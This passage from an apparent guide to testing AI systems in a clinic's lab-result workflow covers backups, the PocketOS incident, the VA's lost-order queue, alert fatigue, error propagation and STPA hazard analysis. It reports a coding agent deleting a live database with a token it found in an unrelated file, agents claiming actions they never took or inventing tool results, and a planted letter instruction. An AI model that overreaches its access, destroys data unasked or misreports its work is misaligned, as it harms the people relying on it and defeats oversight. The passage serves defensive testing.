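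For irreversible actions, such as a permanent deletion, the clinic can require a person's confirmation, build in a delay, and keep backups that the assistant's credentials cannot reach. It should also keep those backups with a different company. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the data of a $124 billion fund. Google's copies in other regions did not protect the data, and the fund recovered because it had a backup with another provider. A clinic can't be sure that a backup works until someone has restored it. To test a backup, staff can load it onto an empty machine, compare its patients and latest appointments with the live database, and time the whole job.

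### The deletion at PocketOS

Several of these faults occurred together in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote the fullest account while the data was still missing and he was in dispute with the suppliers involved. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the data's deletion to 24 April.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers try out changes. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It needed an access token to do this, a kind of password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a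 single command.

The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and, as far as Crane could tell, destroyed the backups too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails.

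The agent's own error was to delete something without being asked to and without checking what it was. Afterwards it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, may not describe the real cause, because a model's account of its earlier behaviour is newly generated text. The agent also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requests them. As quoted, the rule covers commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, so it may not have applied to this deletion.

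The other faults were outside the model:

- **The token's rights.** PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, yet it could also delete storage. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Railway's reply, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but admits that the sign-up steps did not make the choice obvious. Those narrower tokens limit where a token works. Abdelwahab does not say that they limit what it can do there, so a token for the live project might still have been able to delete its volume.
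- **The missing confirmation.** A deletion through Railway's website took effect after 48 hours, and the customer could cancel it in the meantime. The same deletion through the API was immediate. This was documented behaviour: in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained it to another customer, who had lost a volume 11 days before PocketOS did.
- **The backups.** Crane found a line in Railway's documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A backup that disappears with the original gives no protection against deletion.

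Crane confirmed on 27 April that the data had been recovered, in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that Railway recovered a more recent backup. Abdelwahab does not say which copy the company used, but he mentions "disaster backups" that Railway stores offsite, and says the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. So Crane was wrong to think that no recent copy survived. But PocketOS could not see or restore that copy, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

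Other customers cannot count on the same help. One deleted live data with a database command and asked for similar help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, but Railway replied that the two cases were very different.

A token limited to web addresses would have made the agent's command fail. A 48-hour delay would have let Crane cancel it, and a separate backup that he could restore himself would have cut the damage to hours. A confirmation step is less certain to have helped, since an agent can also type "yes". Crane therefore asks for confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as a code sent to someone's phone. He also accepts part of the blame, and PC Gamer quotes him as saying that the company's mistake was to keep a key to its live system on its computer. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

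Crane reports that Railway's chief executive responded that the deletion should not have been possible and that the company had "evals for this". Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, which holds destructive changes for a person to review. If those were the tests the chief executive meant, they covered a different route from the one Cursor took. Testers at the clinic can check for the same gap by leaving a harmless fake token in an unrelated file and seeing whether any agent tries to use it.

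Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to API deletions and has also delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab's outline of the software shows it calculating a deletion time and marking the volume as scheduled. The delay can confuse customers. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a later customer, meirelon, saw a volume still listed after deleting it, assumed the command had failed and kept repeating it. This did no harm because deleting a volume twice has the same effect as deleting it once, which isn't true of actions such as booking a patient.

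### Eleven thousand orders in an unseen queue

A correct instruction can also get lost with no deletion and no AI. In October 2020 a US veterans' hospital in Spokane, Washington, switched to a new record system from the company Cerner, now Oracle Cerner. By June 2021 the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for scans, appointments and other care, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022). (VA is the Department of Veterans Affairs.)

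A doctor placing an order in the new record system had to choose a location from a list, which included locations that the software could not match to that kind of order. If the doctor chose one of these, the screen showed that the order had gone through, but the system put it in a holding list called the "unknown queue". The hospital's staff did not know the queue existed and could not open it. The old record system had rejected such orders and alerted the doctor.

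Reviewers at the department carried out 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events. They rated two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor, meaning without injury. In one of the major cases, a doctor had ordered follow-up psychiatric care for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. The order went into the queue and nobody scheduled the appointment. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and went into hospital.

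A radiology technician reported the fault four days after the launch, after patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders the next day. Fixing the problem took much longer. Staff had to cancel and re-enter each order by hand, and doctors did not get an on-screen warning until February 2022. At a meeting in June 2022, an official told the inspectors that the queue now held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 when they checked that morning.

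The department's deputy secretary disputed parts of the report, blaming mainly data entry errors and objecting to the inclusion of radiology orders, which made up 77% of the total. Excluding them leaves 2,512 orders. The inspectors answered that the system is at fault if it accepts an invalid order and shows it as successful, no matter who chose the location. They did not independently verify the department's data, including its ratings of harm.

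A test of the order screen alone would have passed, but testers would have found the fault by placing one order for every location on the list and asking each department what had arrived. In daily use, comparing the orders doctors signed with the orders departments received would have shown the loss on the first day.

### Alerts that arrive and get no response

Staff may not act on an alert even when it reaches the right screen. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,627 admissions to the general wards of a South Korean hospital during 2023. AI software scored each patient's risk of cardiac arrest from four vital signs and raised an alert when the score reached 95 out of 100. It raised alerts in 2,906 admissions, or about eight new ones a day. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within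 24 hours of the first alert in 48.4% of these admissions.

Cardiac arrest followed in 1.06% of the admissions with a response and 2.07% of those without. Among patients who got a response, bad outcomes were ten times as common when the response took 20 to 24 hours as when it came within four hours.

These figures do not prove that responding saved lives. Staff chose whom to treat, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone could respond, might also count as having had no response, making responding look more useful than it was. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the software. A missing response also does not mean that nobody saw the alert, since the study let doctors decide that no action was needed. But the hospital's rapid response team worked only on weekdays from 07:00 to 18:00, which is 55 of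 the 168 hours in a week, so testers would learn little about nights and weekends by testing the alert during those hours.

Another hospital group changed its system to send automatic alerts straight to rapid response teams. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a study of the change, covering 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. The share of hospital stays in which a team was called rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Other improvements may have contributed, because the study compared periods before and after the change. The hospitals also trained staff and added alerts to the patient record, and one of the study's senior authors said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*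 (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), a review of 54 randomised trials, found uneven results for AI that predicts risk or supports decisions, and concluded that its success depended on how well it fitted into existing work.

Too many alerts can make people stop responding, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* examined non-AI alerts that suggested changes to treatment. Staff acted on fewer than 1% of them, and each further alert in the same visit roughly halved the odds of a response. Alert volume can also rise without any change to the software. At 24 US hospitals, the daily share of patients who set off a sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21% around the arrival of COVID-19, as EHRIntelligence reported, and the University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained.

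A low response rate to alerts doesn't prove fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that staff may dismiss an alert because it is a duplicate or because they have a good clinical reason. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a study of junior doctors in Australia, raises the possibility that busy staff will accept AI alerts automatically because the alerts are usually right, so a high response rate isn't always reassuring.

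One way to limit the number of alerts is to agree on a maximum with staff in advance. *From Sentiment to Signal* gives the example of a 20-bed intensive care unit where software scores each patient six times a day. If 5% of the 120 scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day. If they will accept only two, the rate has to stay below 1.7%. The clinic can do the same calculation. At the rates estimated earlier from Kraishan's experiment, an assistant that flagged every suspicious result would produce about 275 alerts a day. At three minutes each, they would take one nurse almost 14 hours.

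### Testing whether someone could act

Messages can fail in at least five ways, and each needs its own test.

| Failure | Example in the clinic | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The workflow stops, and neither the patient nor the nurse hears anything | Stop the workflow and see how long it takes for someone to find out |
| Misdirected | The text goes to a phone that the patient shares with her mother | Give two invented patients the same number and check what each text reveals |
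| Late | The text about 15:40 arrives at 17:00 | Hold the text back and check that the nurse gets a prompt to phone |
| Duplicate | Two texts give two different times | Stop the sending program just after it sends, restart it and count the texts |
| Excessive | The nurse gets 275 alerts in a day | Replay a busy day and compare the alerts with the number staff can handle |

Alerts can be misdirected to professionals who have no use for them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. The timing of alerts also matters. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) examined 212 admissions to an intensive care unit in Bern after staff reported frequent AI alarms just after patients arrived, when doctors were already at the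 bedside and busy.

A log entry marked "sent" shows only that the workflow finished its part. A delivery receipt shows that a phone accepted the text, but the patient may not have read it. An alert that the nurse has opened doesn't help if she is off duty, cannot open the patient's record, or has no free appointment to offer. Similarly, the physician assistant who receives the alerts at NewYork-Presbyterian can check on only a limited number of patients per shift, according to *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026). Studies often don't check whether the recipient saw the alert and could act on it. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* found slightly faster treatment after several Korean hospitals introduced AI alerts, though the difference could have been due to chance. It did not directly measure whether staff acknowledged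 the alerts.

The clinic can test the whole route with an invented patient whose phone belongs to a tester. At 16:30 on a Friday, testers send a potassium result of 6.3 through the laboratory feed. They note who receives the alert, how long that person takes to open it and whether there is still time to arrange a repeat blood test that day. Then they run the test again and ask the recipient not to answer, to see whether the alert passes to a colleague. They should also show the patient's text message to people who know nothing about the case, to check whether they understand that waiting until Monday could be dangerous, which "You have an appointment at 15:40" does not make clear.

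Between tests, someone can check each afternoon that every patient on the laboratory's list of results at 6.0 or above has come in or spoken to a nurse. With about five names a day, this takes a few minutes, and it finds patients who were missed, whichever stage failed.

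## How an error passes from one stage to the next

A potassium value crosses six interfaces on its way from the laboratory feed to the text message. An error can grow, shrink or become hidden at any of them, so the size of the original fault does not determine how much harm it causes or whether it shows in the result.

### Four things an interface can do to an error

An interface can pass an error on unchanged. The feed sends an outdated 4.4, and the patient record files 4.4.

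A stage can enlarge an error it receives. Suppose a clinic's data feed reports a patient's true value of 6.0 as 5.9. The number is off by less than 2%, but the clinic's rule for same-day appointments starts at 6.0, so the patient gets no appointment instead of an urgent one. Any step that turns a number into a yes-or-no decision can have this effect.

A later stage can correct an error from an earlier one. If the data feed swaps two digits in a patient number, the records system may still match the right patient by her name and date of birth.

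Finally, it can hide the error. If today's value arrives blank and the record fills the gap with last month's 4.4, people no longer see the blank that could have alerted them to the fault.

Whether a stage corrects an error or hides it, the next stage receives a plausible value and no error message. To tell which happened, testers have to compare that value with the true one, which they know if they planted the error themselves.

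Safety engineers use a similar classification. In *Fuzzy-enabled Failure Behaviour Analysis for Dependability Assessment of Networked Systems*, Gallina, Dimov and Punnekkat explain that a component can propagate a failure, transform it into another kind, generate a new one or stop it. Hiding is a transformation because it turns a loud fault into a silent one.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. Because of the renaming, it spent the remaining 81 turns of the task reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

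They also found a clear case of a hidden failure. In 26 of 58 failed runs of another system, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### Correct answers from faulty paths

Masking occurs when a correct final answer hides a fault at an earlier stage. Suppose a patient's potassium was 6.2 last week and is 6.3 today, and the feed sends last week's value under today's date. The assistant correctly books a same-day test, so the run passes. The same fault would be dangerous for a patient whose potassium had risen from 4.4 to 6.3, because the assistant would see a normal value and might not book the test.

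Masking can make a frequent fault look rare. If 1% of the clinic's 1,000 daily results are outdated, the fault occurs ten times a day. Only about 5 results in 1,000 are at 6.0 or above, so an outdated value hides a dangerous one about once every 20 days. A tester who looks only at missed appointments would see about one failure for every 200 faults. Avižienis and colleagues note more generally that many errors never reach the part of a system's state that its users can observe.

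Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for masking in τ-bench, a standard test of customer service agents that simulates airline and shop customers. They re-examined runs from three models, all of which the test had scored as successes. Between 27% and 78% of these runs, depending on the model and the setting, contained a violation, such as the agent breaking a company rule, misstating a policy or claiming an action it had not taken. Under the test's scoring, the models completed between 18% and 58% of tasks on all four attempts. When violations counted as failures, the range fell to between 2% and 24%.

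The exact rates depend on how strict the judge is, and the judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models tested. Some violations, such as failing to answer a customer's question, are more examples of poor service than of faults that could cause harm in other circumstances. Even so, the test's scores alone did not distinguish clean successes from those that involved violations.

### Outputs that return as inputs

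Feedback occurs when a stage's output later becomes part of its input, as with errors saved in memory. For example, blood cells that burst in the tube can make potassium read falsely high. Suppose the assistant wrongly attributes a patient's high potassium result to a damaged sample and writes this in her record. When her next result is also high, the system retrieves the old remark, which makes the assistant more likely to dismiss this result too and add another remark to the record.

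The total depends on how strongly each mistake encourages the next. Let *g* be the average number of further wrong remarks that each wrong remark causes. One initial mistake then leads to

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

wrong remarks in all, provided *g* is below 1. With *g* at 0.5 the total is two, and with *g* at 0.9 it is ten. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the errors continue until someone breaks the loop. A test of one run sees only the first term.

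### When probabilities can be multiplied

Suppose a chain has six stages, each of which works 99% of the time, and that they are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more or less likely. All six then work in

0.99⁶ ≈ 94.1%

of runs. For 1,000 results a day, that means about 59 runs with a failure somewhere, although every stage looks reliable on its own.

A similar calculation applies to checks. Of the clinic's 1,000 daily results, ten are outdated. The model flags 30% of them, which leaves seven. A later check stops half of the remaining seven, so on average 3.5 a day reach patients:

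1,000 × 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 3.5.

If the later check reads the same outdated feed as the model, it compares 4.4 with 4.4 and finds no difference, so all seven get through. Assuming these results conceal high potassium as often as any others, the number of patients who miss an urgent test rises from about 6 a year to about 13.

The multiplication failed because it used the wrong probability. The chance that the model and the check both miss an error is the chance that the model misses it times the chance that the check misses it *given that the model already has*. The second number equals the check's ordinary miss rate only if the two miss errors independently. A test could correctly find that the check stops half of all planted faults if many of them were faults it can detect, such as a booking on the wrong day, but this would not show how often the check catches outdated values.

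Shared causes of failure affect the calculation for six stages much less than they affect the multiplied miss rates of checks. The share of runs without a failure must lie between 94%, if failures never overlap, and 99%, if they always coincide, so 94.1% is close to the worst case. With checks, a shared cause can make the second check miss every error that the first one missed, and multiplying their miss rates would then seriously understate how many errors get through.

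### A second model as a check

Developers often use a second language model to check the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options and models picked among the wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time. Some of the excess may arise because certain wrong answers are nearly right, but even then a checker that makes the same mistake will not catch it.

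How well a checker corrects an earlier stage's error can depend heavily on what it can read. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which maths problems were solved in four steps, each done by an agent that saw only the previous agent's message. The researchers planted a wrong intermediate result after the first step and added an inspector. Final accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector also saw the original problem than when it saw only the faulty message, depending on which of four small open models they used. On two of the models, an inspector that saw only the message did not change the outcome of any of the 120 problems. On the other two, it lowered accuracy by 13 and 19 points when there was no fault to find.

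Passing along every earlier message did not fix this, because those messages contained the fault. In the clinic, the laboratory's own log corresponds to the original problem.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in six arrangements, including voting and debate, on questions that require several documents. False information given to one agent lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same information given to all of them lowered it by 16 to 27. Part of this difference arises because more agents received the false information, but a shared feed would also give it to all of them, and voting cannot remove a mistake that every voter has read.

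### The hallucination snowball

An error can also become harder to recognise as it passes between stages. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents to write financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency without seeing the filings. In their illustration, the researcher gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst then derives an 8.3% increase, the writer attributes the increase to supply chains, and the reviewer approves the result.

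The experiment used 346 false figures, planted in the researcher's output across 140 questions. The false amounts differed from the correct ones by 15% to 40%, and the false percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors checked the text after each stage: GPT-4o, without access to the filings, and a simple program that compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Text examined | Detected by GPT-4o | Detected by the program |
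|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the fall happens before the reviewer starts work. Someone can look up a false cost figure, but to check an 8.3% increase they have to work out which two numbers it came from. By the end, 23.7% of the false figures were found by neither detector. Singh and Pawar count all of these as survivors, though some may have dropped out of the text.

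A further experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the agents and compared three arrangements. With no checks, 60.7% of the false figures remained in the final report. With one check at the end, 58.4% remained. With the same check at every boundary between agents, and a note to the next agent about any wrong figure, 16.2% remained.

The final check could flag a false figure but not remove it, because no agent ran afterwards. The survival rate of false figures with this check could therefore hardly differ from the rate with no check at all. Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than method, but their comparison changes both the timing of the check and its power to correct errors. A final check that could block a report or send it back might do much better.

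The boundary checks also had reference values to compare the agents' figures with, an advantage few real systems have. Only one of the 266 interventions was a false alarm, but in 87 of them the next agent dropped the wrong figure without replacing it with the right one. The rates will differ elsewhere, because the experiment covers one straight chain, financial figures, models well behind current ones, and errors large enough to stand out from rounding.

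The result also shows that multiplying the checks' miss rates can underestimate how many errors get through. The three boundary checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the false figures. If the checks were independent, about 10.6% of the false figures would get past all three, but 23.1% did. All three checks used the same program, so a number in a format the program could not match at one boundary was likely to be missed at the next. The check straight after the researcher caught 75.4% of the false figures, and the other two raised the total only to 76.9%. A clinic with money for one good check should put it where the laboratory's value enters.

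### The same task with and without one wrong argument

Measuring the damage an error does requires fault-free runs for comparison, as in Kraishan's study of tool faults. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran the same tasks twice with the same models, once normally and once with a single planted error. The tasks used simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In the faulty run, software intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as another city, another patient's number or a date 180 days away. The agent then received the result of the altered call.

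Across 1,085 pairs of runs and seven models, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% in the clean runs to 74.5% in the runs with the error. Of the 516 tasks that agents got right in the clean run, they got 286 wrong with the error, mostly because they never repeated the call with the right argument. In 47 pairs, the agent got the task wrong in the clean run but right with the error, which shows how much the runs vary by chance.

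In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call failed, wrong outcomes rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This figure better shows the effect of a silent fault that gets through. However, Gurram chose these pairs by what happened after the error was introduced, so they are not a representative sample of all tasks.

Two models showed almost no effect, but this was not a sign of robustness. Gemini 2.0 Flash called no tool in 165 of its 175 faulty runs and often made up the result instead, so there was rarely a call to corrupt. A robustness score based only on the size of the effect would have ranked it among the best.

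The measured effect also depended on the scoring method. Gurram's main scores come from a program that checks the calls, the resulting state and the values in the answer. When a panel of three language models scored the same runs by comparing answers with a description of the task, the increase was only 2.5 points. A crude text-matching rule gave a decrease, because an answer about the wrong city can still contain the words the rule matches.

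The experiment used old models, and its software did not show agents the required format for each call, which raised the number of errors even in clean runs. The current version of the paper withdraws an earlier estimate that errors propagate with a probability of about 0.62, because the method used did not measure propagation. The paired comparison is sounder, but its percentages are specific to this software and these tools.

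### How much separate tests can predict

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" to mean the process by which components affect one another through their inputs and outputs. These effects can build up, weaken or cancel out. In their example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace chatbot. One component retrieves messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a crisis, and a third responds with a crisis plan. A moment of stress leads to a formal report to the employer, though each component may have done roughly what its designers wanted.

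Neumann and Singh argue that tests of separate components miss such effects, while tests of the finished product may detect them without showing the cause. They compare AI supply chains to a blended soup, in which nobody can pick out the ingredient that tastes wrong. Different firms often control different components, so perhaps nobody can see the whole chain. Neumann and Singh accept that some parts remain separable, so their position is milder than the soup comparison, which taken strictly would make component testing almost pointless. They ask for audits of both components and combinations, and present the cascade as a complement to model tests.

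Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, but experiments by others support its weaker claim well. Whether an inspector helps depends on what it can read, and the harm from false information depends on how many agents receive it. Neither can be seen in a score for one component. However, these findings do not show that a system's behaviour cannot be predicted from its parts, and Yu and colleagues found evidence that it often can.

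Yu and colleagues compared runs with and without a planted error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. They used these changes to estimate how strongly each agent responds to errors, then combined the estimates along the route that messages take. The combined estimates ranked conditions by how far errors would spread, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ranking, where 1 is perfect. A method that ignored the individual agents and related the planted error directly to the final output had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.58.

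That is a success for modular analysis, with two reservations. The predictions of size were much less impressive than the ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct method. The researchers also measured each agent while it worked inside the full chain, so the result doesn't show that testing an agent in isolation would predict as well.

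Engineers have long traced errors through conventional systems. *FPTC*, by Paige, Rose and colleagues, describes a technique that calculates a whole system's failure behaviour from that of its components. Gallina and colleagues object that such techniques usually assume a component always responds to the same input in the same way, which they consider rarely true. Most language models can respond differently to the same input, so testers have to measure how often each kind of response occurs instead of assuming a fixed one.

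Separate tests also show which part is at fault and let testers produce rare conditions in bulk. The clinic sees ten outdated results a day, but testers can give the model 1,000 in an afternoon. If the model flags 300, they should pass the other 700 to the later check, with the record and feed in the state that produced them. If the check stops 350 of those, the calculation can use its 50% rating. If it stops none, the testers have found the shared feed before a patient's case reveals it.

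## Deciding which parts and connections to test

The clinic's chain has seven stages. If each stage can either work or fail in one of four ways, the chain has 5⁷ = 78,125 possible states. Each state would need testing with many patients' results, so the clinic has to choose what to test. A team that chooses the most convenient tests will mostly type questions into the assistant and read the answers.

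A more careful procedure starts from the harm and works backwards:

1. List the harms that the clinic will not accept.
2. Draw how data flows through the system and what controls what.
3. At each interface, find the conditions that could lead to each harm.
4. Rank those conditions.
5. Assign a test to each condition, or record that it has none.

The first three steps follow STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the method in Leveson's handbook. Analysts identify actions that would be unsafe, then look for reasons they might happen. The handbook's main example is an aircraft's brakes, but *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that analysts have recently begun to apply the method to the most advanced AI systems.

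### From harms to unsafe actions

The clinic lists three harms: a patient with a dangerous potassium level is injured because she had no repeat test, someone learns another patient's medical details, or a patient who needs an appointment loses it to one who doesn't. The handbook advises listing harms without naming a component, as the clinic does here, because testers who start with "the model misreads a number" have already decided where to look.

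Each harm corresponds to a hazard, a state of the system that leads to the harm in the worst circumstances. For the first harm, the hazard is that a patient at 6.0 or above ends the day without a repeat test. She may still come to no harm, depending on her heart, which the clinic can't control. The clinic can try to prevent the hazard.

STPA adds a second drawing to the data flow from the laboratory to the text message. This drawing, the control structure, shows commands going down and feedback coming up. The nurse is above the assistant, and the assistant is above the appointments database. A booking goes down to the database, and a list of free times comes back up. A text goes down to the patient, and a delivery receipt comes back to the notification workflow, but no feedback reaches the assistant, so it cannot tell whether the patient knows about her appointment. The clinic needs both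 drawings, because the data flow shows only data that exists and would not reveal this missing feedback, while the control structure at first leaves out the steps a command passes through, where a value can change.

The next step takes one action at a time, such as booking a same-day repeat test, and considers four ways it could be unsafe:

- The assistant does not book a test for a patient whose potassium is 6.3.
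- It books one for a patient at 4.4, who takes the last free place.
- It books one for the patient at 6.3, but only after the clinic has stopped taking blood for the day.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long. This applies only to actions that last, such as reminders that should continue until the patient replies.

Each entry describes the patient's true state, regardless of what the assistant believes. An entry such as "Books nothing because it thinks her potassium is 4.4" would mix the unsafe action with one of its possible causes.

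The handbook calls these four categories provably complete, but analysts can still overlook an example within a category. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a similar six-item checklist and finds language models effective at working through it. Thomas's *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) proposes a more formal way to find the causes, partly to help beginners who may get stuck and partly to help reviewers spot gaps.

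### Conditions at each interface

Analysts using STPA look for reasons the assistant might book nothing for a patient at 6.3, and for reasons she might still miss her test after the assistant has booked it correctly. The table shows both kinds of cause for the clinic's two most serious harms.

| Interface | Could leave a patient without her repeat test | Could reveal a patient's details to someone else |
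|---|---|---|
| Feed to record | Last month's 4.4 arrives under today's date | A result arrives under another patient's number |
| Record to retrieval | The signal that a new result has arrived gets lost | The search returns two patients with the same name |
| Retrieval to model | A scanned letter contains an instruction to book nothing | The input includes a relative's notes from memory |
| Model to booking tool | The request is for next Tuesday | The request carries another patient's number |
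| Booking tool to database | The database saves only half of the booking | The row contains another patient's potassium value |
| Database to workflow | The workflow does not notice the new row | The row contains an old phone number |
| Workflow to people | The text fails and the nurse is off duty | The text goes to a shared phone |

The method also covers losses in which every component works properly, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out. An example would be the clinic's shortage of same-day appointments after it takes over the kidney unit's patients.

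### Ranking the conditions

Each condition is ranked by the harm it leads to, so every condition in the middle column ranks above any that leads to a wasted appointment. Seven conditions are still tied, and the usual way to order them is by likelihood.

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives factors for judging severity and likelihood. Severity rises if the application works in a high-stakes field, affects vulnerable people or connects to other systems. Likelihood rises if nobody reviews the outputs, if there are too many to review properly, or if users can type whatever they like.

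Leveson distrusts such judgements when nobody has measured the rates. She reports in her handbook that real projects have dismissed hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely when there were plausible ways for them to happen, and that people are bad at estimating how often unusual events occur. The kit suggests, for example, that data leaks and hostile prompts may matter less for a medical chatbot because only staff use it. Applying that reasoning to the clinic's assistant could be misleading, because the assistant may seem internal but it reads letters from outside, and its bookings trigger texts to patients' phones.

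The clinic can count how often each fault occurs instead of guessing. It sees about 1,825 results at 6.0 or above each year. If a comparison with the laboratory's log shows that 1% of results are outdated, about 18 of those dangerous results will be hidden. If returned texts show that 2% of phone numbers no longer work, about 36 urgent texts will not reach patients. The clinic would then test the phone numbers first, although they have nothing to do with AI. The nurse's alert would protect some of these patients, but under STPA a condition stays on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may also fail.

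A condition that nobody has measured should stay near the top of the list until someone measures it, because silent faults produce few complaints. The law may also require some tests, whatever their rank.

### Testing from outside and from inside

Each condition needs a test, and IMDA's kit divides tests into two kinds. Output testing treats the application as a black box and checks whether its overall behaviour meets expectations. Component testing examines the application's parts to find the cause of a bad result or to check that a good result was produced as intended. For example, an application can answer correctly even though its search returned irrelevant documents.

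The kit describes two ways to test a component. Testers can run it alone, for example by giving the clinic's retrieval component an invented record and checking which values and letters it selects. Or they can run the whole system with and without it. If the clinic switches off memory and repeats its 200 stored cases, any change in the results beyond normal variation shows how memory helps or harms them.

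Removing a part to see whether it matters can mislead when another part does the same job. Suppose both the database and the nurse would catch a booking for the wrong day. Removing either one changes nothing, so each looks useless. The clinic has to remove both to learn how much it depends on them.

### What 17 organisations chose to test

The Global AI Assurance Pilot shows how organisations make these choices. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had built applications on language models. Sixteen of the applications were already in use, some only by a limited group.

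The organisations first named the risks that mattered most to them. They named inaccuracy for 15 applications, and breaches of use-specific rules and unsafe content for nine each. Unfair bias and reputational damage applied to five each, and security and data disclosure to three each. No category covered whether an output had its intended effect. The organisations had less to test in this respect than the clinic did, since only three applications used a model to direct an agent's workflow and 12 had a person in the loop, though a person can also miss or ignore an output.

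Finding or creating suitable test data was the most common obstacle, in 13 of the 17 cases. In four cases, testers lacked detailed traces from inside the application. This problem may be more common than that, because a firm that tests only outputs has little reason to notice missing traces. Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours in total. The organisers did not ask for the results, so the pilot provides evidence about how firms test but little about how safe the applications were.

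### The report summariser at Changi General Hospital

One of the 17 cases shows what component tests can add. Changi General Hospital in Singapore uses a language model to summarise reports on colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) and tissue samples. The model extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of any polyps, and recommends follow-up based on US guidelines.

The obvious test is to compare the final summary with an expert's. SoftServe, the consultancy that tested the application, added two checks. It compared the extracted facts with facts that medical experts had confirmed. It also rewrote the guidelines as ordinary code and ran the extracted facts through that code to see which recommendation they implied.

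An invented and much simplified guideline shows how the checks work together. Under this guideline, patients should return early if they have at least five polyps or any polyp of 10 millimetres or more. Suppose a report describes six polyps, the largest 12 millimetres across.

| Facts the model extracts | Its recommendation | What the checks reveal |
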